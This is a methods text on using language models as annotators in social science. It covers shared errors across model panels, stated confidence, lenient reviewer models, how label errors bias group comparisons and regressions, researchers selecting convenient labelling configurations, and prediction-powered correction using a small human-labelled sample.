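A test by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, is closer to annotation. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The reference label for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs was the majority view of 100 people. The mean correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

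$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2.$$

All nine models gave the same label to 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The nine models as a panel were 72.0% accurate, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

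However, a researcher without human labels doesn't know which model is best. The nine models averaged about 67.5% accuracy, so the majority vote was still better than picking one at random. More elaborate ways of combining votes did little to improve accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each model's error rates from the votes alone, but it assumes that the models' errors are independent once the true label is known. Its accuracy was 70.7%, slightly lower than the plain majority vote's.

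Newer models are more accurate but still share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot answers. On 400 pairs from a standard benchmark, the models' average accuracy was 92%, and the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, but would have been right about 98% of the time if their errors had been independent. On 300 pairs about safety, the models' average accuracy was 71%, but the majority vote was right 68% of the time.

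Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve the problem. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all crossed company lines. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why even a real reduction in correlation may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

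$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each mislabel 15% of items, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of items that both mislabel from 6.8% to 5.6%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these average correlations within and across model families, respectively, using classifiers that read the internal activity of 15 open models. Replacing one model with a more accurate one can easily reduce the share of shared errors by more.

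Adding weaker models to a panel makes the errors more independent but also more frequent. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open models was only 0.07. Choosing the better panel required reference labels, because a mixed panel of 11 models did better than the three leading models on the safety pairs (71.3% against 68.0%) but worse on the benchmark (91.5% against 93.3%).

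Voting can't recover the correct label when every model is wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs. This result comes from a small number of problems, and from mathematics rather than annotation, but it is another reason not to treat low pairwise correlations as proof that a large panel is safe from shared errors.

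Measuring the errors that models share requires reference labels. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) tried to measure them without such labels. It estimated that the votes of five models were worth about 1.6 independent evaluations, based on how much the number of positive votes varied between packages. But five perfect models would score 1.0 on this measure because they would always vote together, and the measure does not distinguish shared errors from correct agreement.

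### Proving some errors through contradictions

Contradictions can prove that two models share at least some errors. Gorbett and colleagues give models pairs of claims of which exactly one is true, such as "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim, and this can be established without a human labelling which claim is false.

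Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10. In 6 of these, they also both accept the true claim. These 6 contradictions show that the shared error rate is at least 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct answer. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without labels or further assumptions, this lower limit is the best available. The only upper limit is the rate at which both models accept a claim, so every claim they both accept could be false.

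In tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were false. Using contradictions to find errors works worst for models that avoid contradicting themselves, because it misses almost all of their remaining errors.

A researcher annotating speeches could ask the model, in separate calls, whether a speech blames a corrupt elite and whether it is free of such blame. If the answers contradict each other, one of them is wrong, but it may be the answer to the reversed question, which the dataset doesn't use.

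### Stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is costs less than running several models. Reiter and colleagues tested this approach in the half of their task designs in which models gave a confidence score from 0% to 100% with each label. They divided the labels into ten bands by confidence and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of labels that matched a second source. If the average confidence in a band was 90% and 70% of its labels matched, the gap was 20 percentage points. The table shows the average gap over all bands, weighted by the number of labels in each.

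| Labels compared with | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Another run of the same design | 7.4 | 9.6 |
| The same model with another design | 5.0 | 5.9 |
| One human annotator | 21.8 | 16.3 |
| The human majority | 16.0 | 11.1 |

Confidence was therefore closer to how often the model would repeat its label than to how often people would agree with it. Part of the gap for individual annotators arises because people disagree with each other. The gap for the human majority is smaller, but still larger than either gap for the model's own labels.

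Asking the models for a confidence score also changed their labels. On average, it raised the share of tweets labelled offensive by 2.3 points and lowered the share labelled hate speech by 1.0 point. For Llama 3.1 8B, it lowered the hate speech share by 12.3 points. The scores also depended on how the tweets were sent. When the models received six tweets at a time, their average confidence in the offensive-language labels was 6.6 points lower than when they received the same tweets separately.

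Reiter and colleagues conclude that confidence can't replace a comparison of designs, but their results support using it to find unstable labels. They measured how often a tweet whose label changed between designs had a lower average confidence than a tweet whose label stayed the same. With random scores, this would happen 50% of the time. It happened 93% of the time for GPT-5.4, and the figures for all seven models ranged from 68% to 93%.

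Researchers can use a model's low confidence scores to select texts for closer reading, but they shouldn't discard all low-confidence labels and assume the rest are correct. If they store the label first and request the confidence score in a separate call, asking for the score can't change the label.

### Review by a second model

A reviewer model receives a finished label, often with the reason for it, and accepts or rejects it. The main danger is that it accepts almost everything. *Beyond Consensus* measured this on feedback that models wrote about 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. Experts judged the feedback from six models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Fourteen models then reviewed the same feedback, and most accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. The same 26% of the invalid comments were missed by all 14 models,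 and only 2% were caught by all 14.

A reviewer this lenient can still have high overall accuracy. Suppose 7.5% of labels are wrong, and a reviewer accepts 96% of the correct ones and catches 25% of the wrong ones. The reviewer makes the right decision 91% of the time, but the error rate among accepted labels only falls from 7.5% to 6.0%, and two-thirds of the rejected labels are correct.

By simple majority vote, the panel caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. When a minority of four negative votes was enough to reject a comment, it caught 30.9% and still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But the researchers needed human labels to find that four was the best threshold. They also developed a statistical correction for the reviewers' leniency. With expert labels for five of the models that wrote feedback, the correction's largest error in estimating the share of valid comments was 1.2 percentage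 points. Without any expert labels, it was 15.8 points.

The newest reviewers in that study were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, and judging feedback on code is harder than many annotation tasks, so the exact rates shouldn't be applied to current models. The 2026 results from Hossain and colleagues suggest that reviewers have become more accurate, at least on some tasks, but still share many errors. But the 2026 study asked models to choose between two answers, so it doesn't measure how often they accept a single wrong label.

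A reviewer that sees the arguments for competing labels may be less lenient than one that sees only the chosen label. In *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025), four open models wrote reasons for each possible label of 500 sentence pairs, then scored from 0 to 1 how well those reasons supported the labels. When the models saw one reason at a time, their average scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.85. When they saw all their own reasons for a pair together, the averages fell to between 0.50 and 0.73.

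*EVADE* also provides some of the better evidence for model review. Removing labels that the models rejected improved another model's training data more than removing labels that human annotators rejected, as measured by how well the trained model predicted the spread of human opinions. This is useful for training, but it doesn't establish the error rate of the remaining labels.

A review is more informative when it adds evidence that the first model didn't have. Tichý and colleagues used external validators, such as a dictionary, to check models' annotations. Across their tests, corrections and retries fixed 2,715 wrong answers and made 220 correct ones wrong. A second language model with the same codebook and text adds no comparable outside evidence. It may also overrate the first model's answers, especially if both models come from the same company. Kim and colleagues found that a model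 used as a judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, particularly those from its own provider.

### The case for skipping the human check

The best argument for using unchecked labels starts from the finding that recent models agree with careful coders about as often as the coders agree with one another. When a model and a coder differ, the text or codebook is often ambiguous, so there is no more reason to trust the coder's label than the model's. This pattern holds across many kinds of political text, so it should hold for a new collection. A human check would then take time and reveal little.

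The study by Nakamura and colleagues supports the claim about agreement for coders who receive only a codebook, but it didn't test trained coding teams. Equal agreement can also hide errors that all go in one direction.

Ambiguity explains many disagreements, but not all shared errors. In Kohli's test, all nine models differed from the human majority on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs. About half of the errors on those pairs were "contradiction" labels, although only 16.5% of the reference labels were contradictions. The models' errors were also correlated on pairs where at least 80% of people had chosen the same label. A human check can find a lean towards one category on clear texts.

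The argument is weakest when it is extended to a new collection. The three leading models tested by Hossain and colleagues were right 92% of the time on one set of answer pairs and 71% on the other. Their accuracies and error correlations imply that two of them would agree on about 94% of the first set and 84% of the second, so agreement would fall by 10 points while accuracy fell by 21. A researcher who knew only that the models agreed on 84% of the pairs might reasonably think the labels were good enough.

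Two people who each need a minute per text can label 200 short texts in less than seven hours of combined work. Nakamura and colleagues, whose results are the best support for unchecked labels, still advise researchers to label a small random sample by hand before annotating the full collection, mainly to test the codebook. This check is useful even when the model is very accurate. Camuffo and colleagues warn that labels with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate if the errors are related to the variables under study.

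### Tasks that need the least checking

The argument is strongest for facts that a text states outright, such as the date of a meeting or the name of a bill. People can settle disputes about these labels by pointing to a passage. Liu also found that rewording the prompt caused more trouble in interpretive tasks.

Even here, the model needs a way to record that the text doesn't state the fact. *When the Text Is Silent* tested three current models on short texts about people who shared the names of 995 public figures. When the text gave no information, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for made-up names. The other two models didn't show this effect. Of the unsupported labels, 98.6% were true of the famous person.

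Instructions that promised a bonus for every specific answer raised the rate of unsupported labels by 12.4 points, and instructions that threatened to remove inaccurate annotators raised it by 8.7. Replacing names with a placeholder removed the effect, and so did adding a sentence saying that the person may merely share a famous name. Both made gender labels somewhat worse, so researchers should test the safeguards on texts that do contain the information being labelled.

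Unchecked labels are also reasonable for exploration, for example when a historian uses them to choose which of 20,000 letters to read. The historian loses a few minutes on a wrongly selected letter but may never see one that the model wrongly leaves out, which is a greater loss. The finished article shouldn't present the labels' frequencies as measurements.

The third good case is a codebook that people have already tested on similar texts with the same configuration. A team that measured its pipeline on parliamentary speeches from 2015 to 2024 has good reason to expect similar performance on speeches from 2025. It has less reason to expect this for tweets by the same politicians, or after switching models. If the models disagree much more often on the new texts, or the model's confidence drops, the old test may no longer apply. Stable disagreement and confidence levels are reassuring but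 don't rule out new errors that all the models share.

In that situation, a small human check is often enough. If people label 50 randomly chosen new texts and find no errors in the model's labels, the model's error rate is below about 6% with 95% confidence, assuming the human labels are correct. With 100 texts and no errors, the limit is about 3%.

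## How label errors change research findings

A test sample shows how often a model's labels are wrong. Whether the errors change a finding depends on which texts they affect. If a model mislabels one party's speeches more often than another's, labels that are more than 90% accurate can still show a false difference between the parties.

### Two groups with the same true share

Two rates describe a model's errors on a yes/no label. Sensitivity is the share of true "yes" texts that the model labels "yes", which is the same as its hit rate or recall. (In this formula the word describes the classifier, not how much the results change between configurations.) Specificity is the share of true "no" texts that the model labels "no". With a true prevalence of $\pi$,

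$$\text{observed prevalence} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{specificity}).$$

The first term counts the "yes" texts that the model finds, and the second counts the "no" texts that it wrongly labels "yes".

Suppose 20% of speeches are populist in each of two parties, and the model's hit rate is 90% for both. Party B's speakers use angrier language, which the model sometimes mistakes for populism, so specificity is 95% for party A but only 90% for party B. The model then finds these shares:

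- Party A: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 22%
- Party B: 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 26%

The labels are 94% accurate for one party and 90% for the other. With 2,000 speeches per party, the false difference of 4 points has a standard error of about 1.35 points. That gives a z-value of about 3.0 and a p-value of about 0.003, which most journals would accept as clear evidence. Labelling more speeches makes the problem worse:

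| Speeches per party | 95% margin around the difference | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | ±8.4 points | 16% |
| 500 | ±5.3 points | 32% |
| 2,000 | ±2.6 points | 84% |
| 10,000 | ±1.2 points | Almost 100% |

With perfect labels, the last column would be 5% in every row. Adding speeches reduces sampling noise, but the estimate converges to 4 points instead of zero.

The same error rates can also reverse a real difference. If 23% of party A's speeches and 20% of party B's are populist, the model labels 24.6% of A's and 26% of B's as populist, so party B wrongly appears more populist.

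### Errors that are the same in both groups

If sensitivity and specificity are equal in the two groups, the formula gives a simpler result:

$$\text{observed difference} = \text{true difference} \times (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1).$$

Suppose a model correctly labels 90% of the speeches that belong to a category and 95% of those that don't, and these rates are the same in both groups being compared. The measured difference between the groups is then 0.85 times the true difference. A true gap between 20% and 30% appears as a gap between 22% and 30.5%, or 8.5 points instead of 10. A true difference of zero stays at zero, so these errors don't create false findings. They make real differences harder to detect, and in this example the researcher would need about 43% more speeches to compensate.

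Label errors can bias the estimated prevalence of a class even when both classes have the same error rate. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) shows that this bias grows as the classes become less balanced. If a model mislabels 10% of each class, the estimated share is correct for a class that makes up 50% of the data, but it is 14% for a class that makes up 5%.

Errors can also create a false relationship when the label is the explanatory variable, as in the regression of grades on goal specificity. Suppose 100 strong writers have an average grade of 8 and 100 weak writers an average of 6. Half of each group set specific goals, so specificity has no relationship with grades. The model labels everything correctly except for 10 vague goals by strong writers, which it marks as specific because they are well written. The labels are 95% accurate, yet students with "specific"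 goals now average 7.09 and the rest 6.89. In a simulation of this kind of problem, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that an uncorrected estimate had the opposite sign to the true one.

### When the more accurate labels give the worse answer

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulated 10,000 patient records to compare the two kinds of error. Each record showed whether the patient had a bad reaction, and a regression estimated how much a new antibiotic raised the risk. The true coefficient was 1.0.

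| Simulated annotator | Accuracy | Estimated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Flips 15% of labels at random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of reactions among treated patients, 1% among others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of reactions among treated patients, 30% among others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

In Yang and Wang's simulation, the least accurate of three annotators produced the result closest to the truth. The other two had almost the same accuracy, but one's labels made the drug look much safer than it was and the other's made it look more dangerous. Yang and Wang chose the error rates to demonstrate that this can happen, so the simulation can't show how often it happens with real models.

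They also used eight open models at temperature 0 to relabel the data from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme with 5,494 young pupils, human raters' scores for social studies essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35. All were positive and significant, but all were below the original figure, so averaging them would not have recovered it. Gemma 3 27B gave the estimate closest to the original, although its correlation with the human scores (0.65) was lower than the highest among the models (0.73).

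The other study tested whether Russian state television mentions the country's officials more in good economic news than in bad. The original estimate, based on crowd workers' labels, was about 0.24. Some of the models, including two sizes of GPT OSS, reproduced the positive result, but two of the eight reversed it. But a model that reproduced the result and one that reversed it disagreed on half of the news fragments, so even a small comparison of models would have exposed the problem. The essay scores are more worrying because all eight models supported the original conclusion and only the size of the effect was in doubt.

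### How often conclusions change

After reviewing methods papers, Baumann and colleagues carried out the largest measurement of these effects. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published datasets and had 18 models label the texts with five to seven prompts per task. They used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses.

Each hypothesis compared two groups of texts. For example, one asked whether Conservative manifestos in the United Kingdom contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour manifestos. Baumann and colleagues ran the same logistic regression twice, once with human labels and once with a model's labels. They treated the result with human labels as the truth and counted three kinds of wrong conclusion:

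- a false positive, when only the model's labels showed a significant difference
- a missed effect, when only the human labels did
- a wrong sign, when both did but in opposite directions

| Labels from | False positives | Missed effects | Wrong sign | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
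| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Random labels | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The false-positive rate covers hypotheses for which human labels showed no significant difference, and the next two columns cover the rest. The overall risk is half the sum of the three rates, which gives both groups of hypotheses equal weight. The paper's headline result is based on this overall risk, with about 31% of conclusions wrong for the best models and half for the smallest.

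Using labels from larger models led to far fewer missed effects, but the false-positive rate was no lower. Random labels produced few false positives because their errors were unrelated to the groups being compared. The models' labels produced many more, which suggests that many of their errors were related to the groups. Even when an analysis using a model's labels found a real effect with the right sign, the estimated size was often wrong. In such cases, only 2.7% of the estimates from GPT-4o's labels were within 10% of the effect found with human labels.

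Better labelling performance reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it. In one task about children's essays, some labels had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Baumann and colleagues also report that agreement among human annotators didn't predict the risk. That result is weak because they had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, so most tasks had perfect agreement and there was little variation to analyse.

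### Results close to the significance threshold

The study treats the result from human labels as the truth, which explains part of the 31%. Suppose human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and a model's labels give 0.04. The study counts this as a false positive, although the two estimates may be almost identical. If the human p-value is 0.60, the model's labels have to change the estimate much more to produce the same error. The false-positive risk therefore peaked at nearly 70% for hypotheses with human p-values just above 0.05.

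Baumann and colleagues also tested whether the human and model coefficients differed significantly from each other, a measure that doesn't depend on which side of 0.05 a result falls. For GPT-4o, they did in 61% of the cases where the model's labels led to a wrong conclusion. In the other 39%, the data couldn't distinguish the two estimates, so calling the conclusion wrong exaggerates the error. The coefficients also differed significantly in 28% of the cases where GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, and the 0.05 threshold hides these errors. Over all hypotheses, the coefficients differed significantly in 37% of cases.

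The regression with human labels also gives only an estimate from a sample. When Baumann and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, the overall risk hardly changed on average, but false positives made up a larger share of it.

The 31% average depends on the mix of hypotheses tested, so it is not the error rate of published research. Slightly under half of the hypotheses used information that came with the datasets, such as an author's party or gender. A program generated the rest by splitting texts by keyword, by length or at random.

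A researcher without human labels can see only the p-value from the model's labels. Errors were most common when that value was close to 0.05, so a borderline result is a useful warning. A very small p-value is less reassuring than usual, because a systematic error in a large dataset can also produce one, as in the example with 10,000 speeches per party.

### Choosing the labels that give the desired result

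The figures so far apply to researchers who choose a configuration without looking at the result. Baumann and colleagues also asked what a researcher could find by trying every model and prompt and keeping the most convenient result. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one configuration produced a significant difference.

| Desired result | All 18 models | Seven best models | Seven best, and two prompts must agree |
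|---|---|---|---|
| False difference, either direction | 94.4% | 69.7% | 59.0% |
| False difference in a chosen direction | 71–83% | 38–43% | 29–34% |
| Hiding a real difference | 98.1% | 68.1% | 61.4% |
| Reversing a real difference | 68.1% | 19.9% | 13.3% |

The second row is closest to what a researcher would ordinarily be tempted to do, since a researcher with a theory usually wants the difference to go one way. With good models only, the result in that row was possible for about two in five hypotheses. Requiring the same model to give the result with a second prompt reduced the figure to about one in three, so a single confirming robustness check offers little protection if the researcher can choose which check to report.

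Selection can be this effective even though prompt choice explained less than 1% of the variance in a separate analysis of what predicts wrong conclusions. That analysis considered only whether prompts contained examples and whether they were detailed or brief, and it measured whether these features made errors more common on average. Suppose wording A gives a false positive for only the first of two hypotheses, and wording B for only the second. Each wording is wrong half the time, so the choice between them explains none of the variance in errors. Yet a researcher testing either hypothesis can get a false positive by choosing the wording that produces it.

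The statistical model also included each configuration's F1, so any benefit of a better prompt was counted as an effect of performance. All the predictors together explained only 15% of the variance, so most errors could not be predicted from the features that Baumann and colleagues measured. The result therefore gives no reason to think that prompt wording is harmless in a particular study. Carlson and Burbano (2025), in *The Use of LLMs to Annotate Data in Management Research*, found that prompt variations could significantly affect the later analysis when a language model classified sustainability claims in crowdfunding projects.

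The number of configurations (pairings of a model and a prompt) that a researcher tries affects the chance of a false positive more than the choice of any one prompt. The 18 models had an average false-positive rate of about 29%. If each configuration were an independent attempt at that rate, nine attempts would produce at least one false positive 95% of the time (1 − 0.71⁹). Configurations share some errors, so reaching 95% takes more than nine attempts, but 18 models with at least five prompts each allow at least 90.

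### How this differs from p-hacking

Researchers can manufacture significant results by p-hacking, which means trying different analyses, such as dropping outliers, adding a control variable or looking only at women, until the p-value falls below 0.05. Selecting among sets of model labels has the same effect but happens before the analysis begins. Baumann and colleagues call this LLM hacking, and use the term for honest mistakes as well as deliberate manipulation.

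A reader can often test for p-hacking by running other reasonable regressions on the published data. If the author selected among labels rather than regressions, the published regression may be the simplest one possible and may hold up under every alternative analysis, because the rejected labels aren't in the dataset. Only new labels or a record of the rejected ones could reveal the selection.

More data also helps less against false findings caused by label errors than against those caused by chance. The chance patterns that p-hacking exploits usually shrink as the sample grows, but a difference that comes from the model's errors stays the same size and becomes more statistically significant.

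Someone could also manipulate human annotation, for example by hiring several teams and keeping the most useful set of labels, but each attempt would take weeks and mean paying another team. Baumann and colleagues paid about $520 for all their labels and confidence scores from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which covered about 145,000 texts with several prompts each.

The two kinds of selection can add up, because a researcher who has chosen the labels can still choose the analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) studied the choice of analysis by giving the same data to AI agents with different methodological preferences, and the agents reached different but defensible conclusions. Researchers therefore need to fix both the labelling configuration and the analysis in advance.

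### Newer models

All the models that Baumann and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the strongest, GPT-4o, is from 2024. In their data, more capable models had lower overall risk, so current models may well have a risk below 31%. But the gains were already shrinking among Llama models, where the risk fell by nearly 14 percentage points from 1 to 8 billion parameters and by 5 from 8 to 70 billion.

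Timoneda and Vallejo Vera's smaller test included GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5-mini and Gemma 4. They ran regressions on three political science datasets, first with human labels and then with labels from ten combinations of model and prompt. In one dataset, the regression with human labels showed that Republican legislators' tweets were less often uncivil than Democrats' tweets, after accounting for chamber and gender. All ten regressions with model labels showed the opposite, and eight of those results were significant.

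The results for the other datasets were better. GPT-5.5 with examples closely matched the human-label estimate of change over time in whether news articles convey a political threat, while some other models overstated or understated the change. The best models came close to the human-label estimate of how being an incumbent affects whether a candidate's advertisements are negative, while others exaggerated the effect.

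Even the best language-model configuration missed 47% of the uncivil tweets, so a test sample would have given some warning. The case is therefore weak evidence about what happens when a new model labels accurately, but it does show that comparing models can fail as a safeguard. Someone who ran all ten configurations would have seen ten estimates with the same sign and concluded that the finding was robust.

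Averaging labels over prompts, runs and models can't remove errors that the models share. Camuffo and colleagues argue that it does bring the remaining errors closer to random errors, which mainly shrink coefficients. In the tweet data, an older encoder trained on human labels gave nearly the same estimate as the human labels did, probably because it had learned how the human coders separated the categories.

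### How large an error would explain the finding?

A researcher can run the two-party calculation backwards to find how much the model's specificity would have to differ between parties to produce the observed gap. Suppose the model's labels show a 4-point gap, and about 80% of speeches aren't populist. If the hit rate is the same for both parties, a difference in specificity of 4 / 0.80, or 5 points, would produce the whole gap. A 20-point gap would need a difference of 25 points, which is much less plausible for a model that performs well overall.

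A test sample of 200 speeches is too small to rule out a 5-point difference in specificity between parties. If specificity is 95% for one party and 90% for the other, people would have to label about 1,100 speeches, half from each party, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

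## Correcting estimates with a small human-labelled sample

A researcher who can't show that a model makes the same errors for both parties can still estimate the difference between the parties without bias. People label a random sample of the speeches. The researcher then measures how far the model's errors move the estimate in that sample and subtracts that amount from the estimate for all the speeches. This correction is called design-based because it relies on how the researcher drew the sample, not on how good the model is.

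### The correction formula

Let $\hat Y$ be the model's label for a text (1 for "yes", 0 for "no") and $Y$ the label a person would give it. The chance that the text enters the human sample is $\pi$, and $R$ is 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't. The researcher replaces every model label with

$$\tilde Y = \hat Y + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat Y).$$

For a text that nobody checked, $R$ is 0 and the model's label stays as it is. For a checked text, the formula adds the difference between the human label and the model's, multiplied by $1/\pi$. If people check one text in 20, each checked text stands for 20 texts, so the multiplier is 20. A false positive becomes 1 + 20 × (0 − 1) = −19, and a false negative becomes 0 + 20 × (1 − 0) = 20.

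These numbers make no sense as labels for individual texts, but they are right on average. A text enters the sample with probability $\pi$ and stays out with probability $1-\pi$, so the expected value of its corrected label is

$$\pi\left[\hat Y + \frac{Y-\hat Y}{\pi}\right] + (1-\pi)\,\hat Y = Y.$$

The model's label cancels out, so the average of the corrected labels is an unbiased estimate of the share that people would have found if they had labelled every text. This is true even if the model's labels are random or biased towards one party.

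### A worked example

Suppose a model labels 10,000 texts and finds 3,000 positive, or 30%. People label 500 of them, drawn at random:

| | Model: yes | Model: no |
|---|---|---|
| People: yes | 105 | 15 |
| People: no | 45 | 335 |

The 45 false positives are 9% of the sample and the 15 false negatives are 3%, so the model overstates the share of positive texts by 6 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 24%. The formula gives the same result, 3,000 − 45 × 20 + 15 × 20 = 2,400 positive texts. Replacing the model's labels with human ones for only the 500 checked texts would remove a net 30 positives and lower the estimate only to 29.7%.

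Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the 95% margin for an estimate of this kind:

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat Y-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\hat Y}}{N}}$$

Here $n$ is the 500 human-labelled texts and $N$ the 10,000 model-labelled ones. The first variance describes the model's errors. By a formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), it equals the share of false positives plus the share of false negatives minus the square of the net error, or 0.09 + 0.03 − 0.06² = 0.1164. The second is the variance of the model's labels, 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The margin is 3.1 points. (The formula treats the 500 texts as separate from the 10,000, which makes the margin slightly too wide here.)

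The human labels alone also give 24%, since 120 of the 500 texts are positive, but with a margin of error of 3.7 points. People would have to label about 720 texts to reduce the margin to 3.1 points, so adding the model's labels helps as much as labelling about 220 more texts by hand.

The corrected estimate improves on the human labels alone because it adjusts for chance differences between the sample and the collection. Suppose the model had labelled only 28% of the sample positive, compared with 30% of the collection. The sample would then probably contain too few positive texts. With the same net error of 6 points, the human labels alone would give 22%, while the corrected estimate would still be 24%.

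Labelling a million texts instead of 10,000 with the same model would reduce the margin only from 3.1 to 3.0 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small human sample. A model with 1% false positives and 1% false negatives would help much more, reducing the margin to 1.5 points and making its labels worth about 2,600 human ones.

### What the correction needs

The researcher must know each text's chance of selection for human labelling, and that chance must be above zero. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) show in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* that their proof relies on this condition, which a researcher can meet by drawing the sample with a random number generator. Picking texts by hand breaks the condition. Leaving out long speeches to save time also breaks it, and the model's errors on those speeches then stay in the estimate. Texts that arrive after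 the sample was drawn also had no chance of selection.

The chances of being checked don't have to be equal. In the earlier example of sampling by the model's label, people checked 200 of the 1,300 speeches labelled "yes" and 200 of the 8,700 labelled "no", so the multipliers are 6.5 and 43.5. They found 138 false positives and 2 false negatives, which gives a corrected count of 1,300 − 138 × 6.5 + 2 × 43.5 = 490 populist speeches, or 4.9%.

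The second requirement is trustworthy reference labels, because the correction moves the estimate towards the result the human coders would have reached by labelling every text. Suppose 24% of texts are truly positive, and the coders find all of them but also mark 5% of the others as positive. The corrected estimate will then centre on 27.8%, and its margin of error will not account for the coders' mistakes.

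The model's labels must also not depend on the human labels in the sample. Tuning the prompt on those 500 texts would make the correction too small, so the researcher needs to calculate it from the untouched test sample, not the development set.

In a regression, Egami and colleagues' method covers only the case where the corrected label is the outcome. The regression of grades on goal specificity needs a different method because the label is an explanatory variable, so its square also enters the calculation. Corrected labels of −19 or 20 have the right average, but their squares are about 400, which would make the coefficient badly wrong.

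When these conditions hold, the choice of configuration matters less. If one prompt labels 20% of speeches as populist and another labels 26%, their corrected estimates have the same expected value, and the better prompt only gives a narrower margin of error. Researchers should still fix the configuration in advance, because the corrected estimates from a single sample will differ somewhat by chance.

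### Three versions of the correction

The worked example uses the simplest form of prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the estimated effect of the model's errors the "rectifier". They note that survey statisticians have long used the same calculation for averages, under the name "difference estimator", and they extend it to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. For a regression coefficient, the researcher takes the equation that the coefficient must satisfy, measures how much the equation changes when model labels replace human ones, and adjusts for that change.

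This version gives the model's labels full weight, which can make the estimate less precise. If the model's labels in the example had been coin tosses, the corrected estimate would still be unbiased, but its margin would be 5.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the human labels alone. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the model's labels by a number $\lambda$ that the software chooses from the data. At $\lambda = 0$ the model's labels have no influence, and at $\lambda = 1$ the result is the simple correction.

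Tuning helps with decent models too. In the example, a text that the model labels "yes" has only a 70% chance of being positive, so treating the label as a full 1 overreacts. The best $\lambda$ is about 0.63, and it more than doubles the value of the model's labels:

| Estimate | 95% margin | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.7 points | 500 |
| Simple correction | 3.1 points | about 720 |
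| Correction with the best $\lambda$ | 2.7 points | about 950 |

Design-based supervised learning, the method of Egami and colleagues, reaches a similar result by another route. Instead of starting from the model's label, it starts from a prediction of the human label, which a second, conventional statistical model makes from the language model's label and any other information about the text:

1. Divide the texts at random into, say, five parts.
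2. For each part, train the prediction model on the human-labelled texts in the other four parts. This way, no text's own human label influences its prediction.
3. Put the prediction in place of $\hat Y$ in the correction formula.
4. Run the regression with the corrected labels as the outcome.

If the prediction in the example used only the language model's label, it would be 0.70 for a "yes" and 0.04 for a "no", and the margin would again be 2.7 points. Adding a second model's labels or the speaker's party could improve the predictions. If the prediction model is poor, the margin grows, but the estimate remains unbiased in large samples.

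Egami and colleagues tested the method on 18 datasets. In one test, people had sorted 10,000 congressional bills by topic, and a regression related the topic to the sponsor's chamber, party and ideology. Adding GPT-3's labels, which were 68% accurate, made the typical error of the coefficients 14% smaller than with human labels alone. When the prompt included five examples, the error was 31% smaller.

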